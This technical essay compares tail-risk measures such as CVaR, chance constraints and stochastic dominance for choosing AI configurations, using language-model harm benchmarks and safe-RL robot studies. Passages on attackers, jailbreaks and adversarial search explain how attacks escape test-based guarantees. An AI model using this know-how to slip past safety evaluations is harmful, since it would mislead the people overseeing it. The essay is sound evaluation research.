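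There is some evidence that tail scores help with real shifts. Li and colleagues used satellite images taken before 2013 to choose among four models that classify land use. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, at 2.44 compared with 2.78 for CLIP WiSE-FT, but CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT had the lower average loss, at 2.84 compared with 2.94, and the gap was much larger on images from Africa, at 3.08 compared with 4.46. This is one dataset and four models, and CLIP models already had a reputation for performing well on new data, so the example shows that a tail score can identify the better model but not how often it does. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because the new images are not a reweighting of the old ones.

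Choosing the limit is mostly guesswork. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how much robustness is right. For an assistant already in use, one reasonable check is how much each user group's share of the total has grown in past years. If no group's share has more than tripled, α = 0.1 leaves a good margin.

### Failures much rarer than the tail share

The same arithmetic limits how much a rare disaster can raise CVaR. Suppose a configuration acquires a new failure with probability p, well below α, and severity s. The failure adds p × s to the mean. It displaces milder cases from the tail, so it adds slightly less than p × s/α to CVaR. Because CVaR is subadditive, any change that only adds losses raises it by at most the CVaR of the added losses, which is at most their mean divided by α. CVaR is therefore at most 1/α times as sensitive to added losses as the mean is, or 20 times at α = 0.05.

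A failure of severity 1,000 that happens once in 100,000 cases adds 0.01 to the mean and 0.2 to CVaR, which is 20 times as much but still small. If policy B had this failure, its CVaR would rise from 12 to about 12.2. It would still rank ahead of a policy with a steady loss of 12.5 and no disasters, even though B would produce about a hundred of these failures over ten million cases.

A configuration can have a low CVaR and a much higher rate of disasters. Suppose configuration M has a loss of 1,000 in 600 of every million cases and no loss otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.0006 × 1,000/0.05 = 12, the same as B's. The probability bound is exact for M, and it still allows 600 disasters in a million cases. A developer who considers M clearly worse than B needs either a much smaller α or a severity scale that scores such a failure far above 1,000.

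### Attackers and inputs outside the test distribution

Ordinary shifts make some inputs a few times more common, but an attacker who finds an input that works can send only that input. If it had a probability of one in a million in the tests, the attacker has made it a million times more common, while the guarantee at α = 0.05 only covers inputs that become up to 20 times more common. The average loss in the attacker's sessions is the loss on that input, however low CVaR is.

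The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that had zero probability in the tests, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. These include jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and also harmless novelties such as a language or tool missing from the tests. Duchi and Namkoong mention an alternative, Wasserstein sets, which allow cases to move to new inputs within a set distance of the old ones. Wasserstein sets are harder to compute, and for a language model somebody would first have to define a distance between prompts that reflects how differently the model might respond.

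Attackers build inputs from scratch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes spammers who put their advertisement in an image designed to get past the filter. The image isn't a modified version of an ordinary email, and the spammers adapt it when the filter changes. If the tests include known attacks, the guarantee covers those attacks, with the usual limit on how much more common each can become. But the limit assumes that the mix of attacks doesn't depend on which ones succeed, and attackers drop the ones that fail.

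### What stricter measures cost

A smaller α raises the limit on reweighting, so rare disasters count for more. At α = 0.00001, the failure with severity 1,000 would make up the whole tail, and CVaR would be 1,000. But with a sample of 2,000 tests, the formula in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the highest loss in the sample for every α of 0.0005 or less, so lowering α further doesn't change the estimate. A failure that never occurred in the tests has no effect on it.

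Mistakes also make up a larger share of a smaller tail. At α = 0.01, a judge with a false alarm rate of 1% can fill the whole tail with mistakes. Zhai and colleagues saw the effect of such mistakes in their *DORO* experiments, where a small network trained to predict reoffending had lower and less stable accuracy when trained on CVaR than on the average. Performance recovered after they removed about a fifth of the examples, chosen for their high losses, and suffered again when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. The flipped labels barely affected ordinary training. They propose discarding the small fraction of examples with the highest losses before computing the tail. That makes sense when those examples are mostly labelling errors, but in a safety test they may be the failures the developer is looking for.

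A low true maximum score would be the strongest guarantee, since it would hold for every input in the test distribution, however often an attacker repeated it. But a language model that picks its words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any output, so the true maximum is probably at the top of the scale for nearly every configuration and cannot distinguish between them. The maximum of a sample can distinguish between them, but it depends on a single output and tends to rise with the number of tests.

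Adversarial search is the better way to test a system against attackers. People or programs look for inputs that cause severe failures, however unlikely those inputs are, so they can find failures that random testing would almost never reach. But a search can miss the worst failure, so the worst loss it finds is only a lower limit on the worst loss possible, and a developer needs an upper limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* reports that later attacks showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than originally claimed. Even for small changes to an input, computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, which means no known method does it efficiently for large systems.

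A comparison by search is also fair only if every configuration faces an equally capable attacker. Otherwise, a configuration can look safer because the attack was poorly suited to it. The same paper suggests checking that a search with more access to the system never finds less. If an attacker who can see a model's internals does worse than one who can only send it prompts, the search was incomplete, and its result should not be used to choose a configuration.

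## Rules for turning tail scores into a choice

After calculating a tail score for every configuration, a developer still needs a rule for choosing one. The obvious rule is to choose the configuration with the lowest CVaR. Other rules use a weighted sum of the average and the tail, a limit on CVaR combined with a measure of usefulness, or a comparison at every tail share. These rules can lead to different choices even when every score is exact.

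Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on each of three new configurations, A, B and C, which are unrelated to the policies A and B above. A has a loss of 2 on every test. B has a loss of 100 on ten tests and no loss on the rest. C has a loss of 22 on fifty tests and no loss on the rest. The developer also measures how many ordinary tasks each configuration completes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
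| Average loss | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 22 |
| Tasks completed | 70% | 90% | 85% |

B has the lowest average, and A has the lowest CVaR at both tail shares. B's CVaR is slightly better than C's at α = 0.05 and much worse at α = 0.01. We can treat these results as the true distributions to keep sampling error out of the comparison.

### The lowest CVaR

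To use this rule, the developer has to commit to a set of tests, a severity scale and a value of α. In the example, A has the lowest CVaR at every α below 0.5, so its win doesn't depend on the exact value, but the order of B and C does. For any α between 0.01 and 0.05, B's CVaR is 1/α and C's is 22, so their order changes at α = 1/22, or about 0.045. B has the lower CVaR at α = 0.05 (20 against 22), and C has the lower CVaR at α = 0.04 (22 against 25). A developer who had seen the results and preferred B could report the worst 5%, and one who preferred C could report the worst 4%. Because neither choice would look odd, the developer should write down α before running the tests.

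The rule also uses only the losses in the tail. If A had a loss of 19 on every test, it would still beat B at α = 0.05, because its CVaR would be 19 and B's is 20, even though A's average loss would be nineteen times B's. The rule doesn't measure usefulness either. A configuration that refuses every request produces no harmful output, so it has a CVaR of 0 and beats any configuration that sometimes causes harm.

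### Choosing the tail share

Using the worst 5% (α = 0.05) is mostly a convention. No formula gives the right α, but the guarantees described earlier set an upper limit. α must be 0.02 or lower to protect every group that makes up at least 2% of users, and the same limit applies to covering inputs that become fifty times more common after launch.

Judge errors and small samples are both reasons to choose a larger α. The judge's false alarms make up a larger share of a smaller tail, and at α = 0.02, the tail of 1,000 tests contains only 20 results. A developer who needs a small α therefore has to run more tests and check the tail by hand, or accept a weaker guarantee.

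It also helps to compute the ranking for a range of tail shares. If one configuration ranks first at every share from 0.01 to 0.1, as A does, the developer doesn't need to settle on an exact value. If A weren't available, the choice would be between B and C, whose order changes with the tail share, and the developer would have to decide whether ten losses of 100 are worse than fifty losses of 22. That depends on what the numbers stand for. If 22 is a rude answer and 100 is a deleted database, C is better, and a convention about the worst 5% shouldn't override that.

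### A weighted sum of the average and the tail

A developer who cares about both the average and the tail can minimise

(1 − w) × average + w × CVaR(α)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both w and α have to be fixed in advance. At α = 0.01, B has the lowest sum when w is below about 0.0013, C when w is between 0.0013 and 0.043, and A when w is higher. C never has the lowest average or the lowest CVaR at any tail share, so a weighted sum can find a compromise that the two simpler rules miss.

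These weights look small because the tail contains so few results. In the sum, a result outside the tail has a weight of 1 − w, and one inside it has a weight of 1 − w + w/α. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, a result in the tail counts 101 times as much as one outside, so a developer who picks w = 0.5 as an even compromise is close to using CVaR alone. Starting from the ratio is easier. If results in the worst 1% should count three times as much as the others, w is about 0.02, and C is the best choice with a sum of 1.5, compared with 2 for A and 2.9 for B.

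Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, use a sum of this kind in a self-driving car. The candidates are the car's possible next movements, so the rule selects actions and not whole systems. A planner proposes 64 trajectories, and a network predicts how each would turn out in four possible futures. It also predicts ten quantiles of the outcome, where higher is better. The score is

mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × standard deviation

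which gives equal weight to the mean and the CVaR and subtracts a penalty for outcomes that vary between futures. The CVaR is the average of the two lowest quantiles, so α is 0.2.

Adding this ranking rule as the last component raised the driving score from 93.9 to 94.2 on the NAVSIM-v1 benchmark and from 50.6 to 51.3 on the hard part of its successor. The complete system improved on the planner it was built from by 1.1 points on the first and 3.0 on the second, so most of the gain came from other changes, mainly better predictions of what each trajectory leads to. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so a gain of 0.3 could be chance. The system also made slightly less progress along its route than the original planner, as one would expect from more cautious choices.

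Four futures are few for measuring a tail, since a hazard that would arise in one future out of fifty will usually be missing from all four. The standard deviation penalty can also bring back the problem described earlier, in which a candidate loses to one it is never worse than. Suppose all three parts of the score came from the same equally likely futures. With more than 26 futures, a trajectory with the same outcome in every future would beat one that did better in a single future and equally well in the others. With four, the penalty is too small to cause this, but the problem could affect a developer who used the same formula for a test with 1,000 cases.

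### The most useful configuration under a limit

Under this rule, the developer discards every configuration whose CVaR is above a limit and picks the most useful of the rest. Abhishek and colleagues recommend CVaR for this kind of filtering, and for sorting models into tiers, in preference to a full ranking. The developer has to fix α, the limit and the measure of usefulness. With the share of completed tasks as the measure, the choices in the example are:

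| Limit on CVaR | Choice at α = 0.05 | Choice at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | A |
| 21 | B | A |
| 25 | B | C |
| 100 | B | B |

With a limit of 25, all three configurations pass at α = 0.05, and B completes the most tasks. At α = 0.01, B fails and C is the more useful of the other two.

One way to set the limit is to apply the probability bound given earlier to the highest acceptable rate of severe failures. If losses of 100 or more may occur in at most 1% of cases, the limit at α = 0.05 is 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. B just passes, but C fails with a CVaR of 22, even though it never has a loss above 22, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with that CVaR.

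An advantage of a limit is that it can reject every configuration, whereas the lowest-CVaR rule always selects one, even if all the candidates are dangerous. But when none passes, it is tempting to raise the limit, and raising it after seeing the results means it no longer restricts the choice.

The other weakness of a strict limit is that a CVaR of 20.1 fails while one of 19.9 passes, though the difference may be noise. If more useful configurations also tend to be more harmful, the chosen one will often score just under the limit, where a small error is enough to hide a violation. Chen and colleagues address this by choosing a setting whose true tail risk stays under the target with a stated level of confidence.

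A limit can also lead to choices that no weighted sum of usefulness and harm would give. If C completed only 72% of tasks, the developer would still choose it at α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, ahead of A with 70%. If the developer instead subtracted k points of task completion for each point of CVaR, C would beat A only if k were below 0.1 and B only if k were above 0.23, so no value of k would select C. A limit is probably the better rule for most deployments, because task completion and harm have no common unit, and it is easier to say how much harm is too much than to set an exchange rate between them.

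### Limits on the probability of harm

A developer can also limit how often the loss exceeds a threshold t. This limit, called a chance constraint, allows at most a share α of cases above t, which is the same as requiring VaR(α) to be at most t. CVaR is never below VaR, so requiring CVaR(α) to be at most t is at least as strict.

In the example, "at most 2% of cases above 10" admits A and B but excludes C, while "at most 0.5% of cases above 50" admits A and C but excludes B. Like VaR, a chance constraint ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, so it is a reasonable choice only when those losses are all about equally bad.

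Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply the idea to fine-tuning. Training a finished model further on new data can weaken its refusals. For each of 5,000 safe example answers, they measure how much less likely the fine-tuned model is to give that answer than the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. Their rule allows at most 5% of the examples to drop by more than 0.1 on this scale. They also prove that a limit on the average drop cannot guarantee this.

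Gradient-based training can't work with a count of violations, since small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each violation with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

Here Δ is the worsening on one example, τ is the threshold of 0.1 and β is a steepness of 10. With these values, the ramp is 10Δ when an example gets worse and 0 when it doesn't. Its average must be at most 0.05, so the average worsening, counting improvements as 0, must be at most 0.005. Setting η = 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then shows that CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The paper presents its method as a limit on the probability of harm, but the condition it uses in training also limits CVaR to the same threshold. Training meets that condition only approximately, because it estimates the ramp's average from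 ten examples at each step.

In the main experiments, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The researchers then used a classifier to flag harmful responses to 700 new prompts. The results for Qwen 3.5 4B, an open-weight model, were:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Responses flagged | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | Ordinary | 54.6% | 97.3% |
| Classifying sentiment | With the limit | 34.0% | 95.7% |
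| School mathematics | Ordinary | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| School mathematics | With the limit | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The classifier flagged 35.0% of the model's responses before fine-tuning on these tasks, so the method roughly preserved the starting level. The method reduced accuracy slightly on sentiment and by more than half on mathematics. The limit applies only to changes from the reference model, so a model can meet it and still be unsafe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier flagged 78.6% of responses before fine-tuning on the sentiment task and 77.6% after.

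Varying the tolerated share between 1% and 20% on the sentiment task made little difference. The share of flagged responses stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. This may be because the limit applies to stored answers, while the test uses new answers to other prompts. The main comparison does not include a version of the method that limits the average instead of the tail, so its results are weak evidence that the improvement came from controlling the tail.

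### Dominance at every tail share

A developer can avoid choosing α by looking for a configuration whose CVaR is no higher than another's at every tail share. This condition is second-order stochastic dominance, which *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) also expresses as a comparison of expected shortfall at all levels. First-order dominance is stricter. It requires VaR to be no higher at every tail share, which guarantees the same for CVaR because CVaR is an average of VaRs.

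None of A, B and C dominates another. A has a lower CVaR than B for α below 0.5 and a higher one above it. A and C cross at 0.55, and B and C cross at 0.045. But suppose there is a fourth configuration, D, with a loss of 55 on twenty tests and no loss on the rest:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 22 | 22 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 22 | 55 |
| VaR, α = 0.03 | 22 | 0 |

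C's CVaR is never higher than D's and is lower for every α below 0.05, so C dominates D in the second-order sense. C doesn't dominate D in the first-order sense, because D causes harm on fewer tests and has a lower VaR than C at α = 0.03.

Dominance is attractive because it survives many changes of the severity scale. If C has second-order dominance over D, C's average loss is no higher than D's on any increasing scale where each further unit of harm counts at least as much as the one before. For example, squaring the losses gives averages of 24.2 for C and 60.5 for D. A scale that compresses severe harms can reverse the order. Taking square roots, for instance, gives 0.23 for C and 0.15 for D. If C has first-order dominance, the condition given earlier, no change of scale that keeps the grades in order can reverse the ranking.

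Developers can also use dominance to check the other rules. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes that CVaR characterises second-order dominance and VaR characterises first-order dominance. A developer who minimises CVaR, or a weighted sum of CVaR and the average, will therefore never rank a dominated configuration above the one that dominates it, although the two can tie, as C and D do at α = 0.05. Minimising VaR does not guarantee this, as *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) also points out. For example, a chance constraint of "at most 3% of cases above 10" admits D and excludes C.

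The main problem with dominance is that it often gives no answer, as with A, B and C. A single result can also overturn it. If one of C's fifty losses were 56 instead of 22, C would have a higher CVaR than D at α = 0.001 and would no longer dominate it. It is therefore sensible to use dominance as a first filter, where the developer drops every configuration that another one dominates, unless the dominated one is more useful, and then applies a different rule to the rest.

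More recently, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applied dominance to training. It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences, by requiring the model's distribution of harm to dominate a reference model's in the first-order sense. It reports more robust safety and competitive helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF, an earlier method. As with the fine-tuning limit, the result depends on how safe the reference model is.

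### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, turned dominance into a method that ranks every model, even when none dominates another. They start from integrated quantiles, which in terms of losses are

I(p) = ∫₀^p VaR(u) du = p × CVaR(p)

This is the amount that the worst share p of cases contributes to the average loss. X dominates Y when I_X(p) is no higher than I_Y(p) for every p. If the two curves cross, the violation ratio measures how far X is from dominating Y:

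ε(X, Y) = ∫₀¹ ((I_X − I_Y)⁺)² dp / ∫₀¹ (I_X − I_Y)² dp

The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X, and the ratios in the two directions add up to 1. A developer can accept a ratio below a fixed threshold, such as 0.25, as near enough to dominance. Nitsure and colleagues also offer a relative version without a threshold, which averages each model's ratios against all the others and puts the lowest average first. Applied to the example, it gives:

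| Violation ratio of | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | – | 0.55 |

If A and B are the only candidates, B narrowly wins, by 0.49 to 0.51. If C is added, A ranks first. The choice between two configurations can therefore depend on a third that nobody would deploy, so the developer has to fix the list of candidates in advance.

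The close result between A and B also shows that the ratio is not very sensitive to the extreme tail. B's CVaR at α = 0.05 is ten times A's, but the integral covers all values of p from 0 to 1, and the worst 5% is only a twentieth of that range. If B had one loss of 1,000 in place of ten losses of 100, its ratio against A would rise only from 0.490 to 0.499, and it would still win. A developer mainly worried about rare disasters should use CVaR at a small α instead.

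Nitsure and colleagues combine several metrics into a "metrics portfolio". They pool the results of all the models and replace each score with its percentile in the pool, so that every metric runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Then they take a weighted geometric mean of each output's percentiles, which treats the metrics as independent. An alternative method accounts for dependence between them by counting the share of pooled results that an output beats on every metric at once, but it took about 1.5 hours for 5,000 samples, compared with 0.87 seconds for the geometric mean.

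Percentiles make scores on different scales comparable, but they discard severity. In the pooled results of A, B and C, a loss of 100 becomes 0.003, a loss of 22 becomes 0.02, a loss of 2 becomes 0.35 and no loss becomes 1. The gap between no loss and a loss of 2 is now nearly twice the gap between a loss of 2 and a loss of 100. The average percentile in the worst 5% is 0.35 for A and 0.80 for B, so B looks safer in the tail, even though A's average loss there is a tenth of B's. For harm scores, it is worth building a common severity scale instead.

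The last step accounts for sampling error. Nitsure and colleagues resample the test results 1,000 times to estimate how much the violation ratios vary, then test every pair of models, using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of comparisons. They rank the models by how many of these tests each one wins, a method called a Borda count. The theory behind the tests assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't strictly cover a judge that gives most outputs a 0.

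They tested the method on 12 language models and 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics of how well an output matched the expected answer. The models are now old, so the rankings matter only as part of the method's history. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic for how often a model beats the others, but eleventh by first-order dominance and twelfth by second-order dominance, so most of its fall came before the step from VaR to CVaR. The same four models took the top four places in all three rankings, and Open Assistant always came first, so a developer who wanted only the best model would have made the same choice with any of them.

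A second experiment measured the toxicity of five models, with about 200,000 completions for each. First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts and mostly agreed on the toxic and non-toxic subsets. Whether the judge scored the completion alone or together with its prompt made more difference than the choice of dominance order. On toxic prompts, including the prompt moved Llama 2 70B from fourth place to first.

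The toxicity data also include a real example of the problem with standard deviations. When models were scored for identity attacks in their completions of non-toxic prompts, the mean minus the standard deviation ranked Llama 2 7B ahead of MosaicML's MPT 30B. Second-order dominance and the mean combined with CVaR both ranked MPT first. Nitsure and colleagues attribute such disagreements to long tails in the scores.

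## Average and tail compared in measured systems

Selecting by the tail makes a difference only if some configurations rank differently by CVaR than by average loss. The examples so far were constructed to have this property, so they don't show how often it occurs in real systems. Two studies from 2026 measured average loss and CVaR, one for language models and one for simulated robots. Both papers argue that averages hide dangerous tails, but their tables support this much better for the robots.

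### Eleven language models

In the *SHARP* study, three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored the eleven models' answers to the 901 prompts from 0 to 1 on each of the four kinds of harm, without seeing which model had written them. Abhishek and colleagues combined the three scores with a formula whose result lies between their average and their maximum. If one judge gives a 1 and the others give 0, the combined score is 0.78, compared with an average of 0.33. The formula therefore preserves most of a severe score from a single judge, even when that judge is mistaken.

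They then put the four harm scores on the logarithmic scale described earlier and add them up to get a "log-risk" for the answer. At α = 0.05, CVaR is the average log-risk over each model's 45 worst prompts:

| Model | Average log-risk | CVaR | Share of total log-risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
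| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

No pair of models in the table supports the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. Abhishek and colleagues illustrate the claim with DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, whose CVaRs are more than three times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but whose averages are about eight times as high as Sonnet's.

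They also write that the models are further apart in the tail than on average. This is true in absolute terms, since the range is 6.7 for CVaR and 2.0 for the average. In relative terms, the averages are further apart, since the highest average is nearly fourteen times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is five times the lowest.

For choosing a model, the order matters more than the spread, and ranking by the average gives almost the same order as ranking by the tail. Of the 55 pairs of models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth by both measures, although an appendix presents them as a "decision flip".

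### Whether the one reversal is real

To estimate sampling error, Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model. They call two models separable if the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs excludes zero. By this test, 44 of the 55 pairs (80%) are separable.

The paper doesn't report an interval for the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their separate intervals, 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude and 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini, overlap. That alone doesn't show that the difference is noise, because all models answered the same prompts, and some of the error could cancel out in the difference. But very little cancels out for the six pairs whose intervals the paper does list, which are at most about a tenth narrower than they would be if each model had answered its own set of prompts. If the same holds here,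 the difference of 0.28 has an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so the reversal could easily be noise. The two models' averages, 0.449 and 0.463, are just as hard to tell apart.

Other evaluation choices change the order as much or more. Changing α from 0.05 to either 0.1 or 0.025 reverses one pair. Removing GPT-5.1 from the panel of judges leaves the order unchanged, but removing either of the other judges reverses three pairs. Taking the CVaR of the largest of the four harms, instead of their combined log-risk, reverses four pairs.

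*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports similar instability for a different benchmark. It ranks six models by their rate of harmful responses under twelve wordings of the judge's instructions. On average, two wordings disagree on the order of slightly less than one in fifteen pairs of models. The safest and least safe models keep their places, while models in the middle with similar scores sometimes swap. A developer with limited time would probably learn more from trying a second panel of judges than from switching between average and tail scores.

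### Tiers and limits

Abhishek and colleagues recommend grouping models into tiers, based on whether their CVaR intervals overlap, instead of ranking them individually. If each model shares a tier with every model whose interval overlaps its own, the paper's figures give three tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is alone in the safest tier, the next five models in the table form the second, and the last five form the third.

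The intervals for the average give the same first two tiers but split the third, putting the two Llama models in their own tier, so the average separates these models slightly more finely than the tail does. Filtering by a CVaR limit also makes little difference here, because almost any CVaR limit admits the same models as some limit on the average. The exception is a CVaR limit between 3.50 and 3.78, which admits Gemini 1.5 Pro but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

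The last column of the table shows one reason for the agreement. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk comes from its worst 5% of prompts, so its average largely measures its tail. The Llama models have worse tails, but they also do worse on ordinary prompts. Without each model's worst 5% of prompts, the average log-risk is about 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.8 for Llama 3.1 405B.

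The judges are a possible source of bias, since two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also candidates, and Claude came first. But one lenient judge has a limited effect. If two judges give an answer 0.8 and the third gives it 0, the combined score falls only from 0.8 to 0.72. Favouritism by one judge probably explains only part of Claude's lead, though the other judges could share that judge's preferences. Abhishek and colleagues leave a test with separate judges for later work. The intervals also account only for the choice of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, so the intervals don't include how much a score would change if the models answered again, and repeated sampling can change a ranking.

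### Robots that are safe on average

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. They trained simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of test tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and each safety violation, such as entering a hazard, adds to the episode's cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. Its total reward, called the return, measures usefulness here.

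Most standard algorithms try to keep the average cost within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and set α at 0.1, so CVaR is the average cost of the ten worst episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if this is at most 25. Five algorithms produced these results on a task called PointGoal1:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
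| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only policy with an average cost within the budget, but the cost in its ten worst episodes was 5.6 times the budget. It ranks first by average cost and fourth by CVaR. Across this and two other navigation tasks, the policies' CVaRs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so none of the policies was safe in its worst episodes.

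OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, penalises actions according to the worst quarter of their predicted costs. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push an object, it had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. The reported ratio is 10.2, slightly above the maximum possible value of 10 at α = 0.1, because the average is rounded. Almost all of the cost therefore came from the ten worst episodes.

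These two policies are clear examples of an average that hides a dangerous tail, but they also hardly perform their tasks. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was about a ninth of the best return, and OQ-SAC's return on PointPush1 was −0.1. A developer who checked usefulness would have rejected both without looking at the tail. The policies with high returns on PointGoal1 were over budget on average, so the average was enough to reject them too.

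### Tightening the constraint

Having found these tails, Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring them within the budget. They had records of 38 training runs with four kinds of stronger constraint:

- In feasibility gating, a network learns to predict which states lead to violations, and the policy pursues reward only where it can still avoid them.
- With the budget as part of the state, the robot observes how much of its budget is left, and a penalty replaces its reward once it has overspent.
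- A tail-driven Lagrangian raises the penalty on cost according to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or according to their average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A quantile critic predicts a whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty for the upper end of it.

None of the methods worked. On PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero as the penalties became stronger, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The researchers repeated the test on PointButton1 with the last two methods, and the return was again near zero while CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

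A robot that achieves almost nothing can still commit many safety violations. Tetteh and Fleming found that violations in the worst navigation episodes accumulate over long stretches, which suggests that a robot stuck in a bad place keeps committing them. A strong penalty can therefore discourage the robot from doing its task without teaching it to avoid violations. Tetteh and Fleming tentatively explain that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing violations also discourages useful movement.

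The results were very different for locomotion, where the robot earns reward for moving and incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3.

Training on the tail was not necessary for a safe tail. On the Hopper task, a version of OQ-SAC trained on average cost had a CVaR of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, compared with 1.0 and 877 for the full method. It was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah, the other task the researchers tested it on. Ordinary Lagrangian methods also reached safe tails on these tasks when trained with an average budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although the researchers did only one training run per setting. A developer can therefore test finished policies with CVaR without training on it, and can include policies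 trained on average cost among the candidates.

### Why the robots differed

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's evaluation episodes stayed within the budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% did, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes had almost no return.

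Part of this account is true by definition. If ten or more of the 100 episodes have a cost above 25, every episode in the tail is over the budget, and so is CVaR. A tail-safe policy can therefore have at most nine unsafe episodes, and if its average return is high, most of its safe episodes must be productive. The account mostly describes a successful policy and doesn't explain why a robot can keep most of its reward while staying below a speed limit but not while avoiding hazards.

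The evidence also cannot separate the type of task from the pattern of costs. Every task with a safe tail was a locomotion task, and every task without one was a navigation task. To vary one thing at a time, the researchers changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
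| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

CVaR rose with the number of hazards, except for the policy with two hazards. But there was only one training run for each number, and none was tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't show where control becomes possible. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and highly productive, but the tail still exceeded the budget.

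Tetteh and Fleming also set OQ-SAC's penalty separately for each task and mostly used three training runs per method. Their results are good evidence that these methods fail on these navigation tasks, but much weaker evidence that no method could control the tail there.

### How often the order changes

A third study, *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), gives a larger comparison of robot policies. It proposes a training method that adds a penalty when several networks disagree about the cost of an action, and compares it with six other methods on five tasks, with five training runs per method on each task. Of the 175 policies, 18 stayed within the cost budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. A policy that passes on CVaR must also pass on the average, so the two criteria gave the same result for the other 157.

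Their tail measure is crude. They evaluated each policy in 20 episodes at α = 0.05, so CVaR is simply the cost of the single worst episode. Still, the tables from all three studies allow a count of how many pairs of candidates change order between the average and CVaR:

| Study | Candidates | Pairs | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhishek and colleagues | 11 language models | 55 | 1 |
| Hou and colleagues | 7 methods, 5 robot tasks | 105 | 5 |
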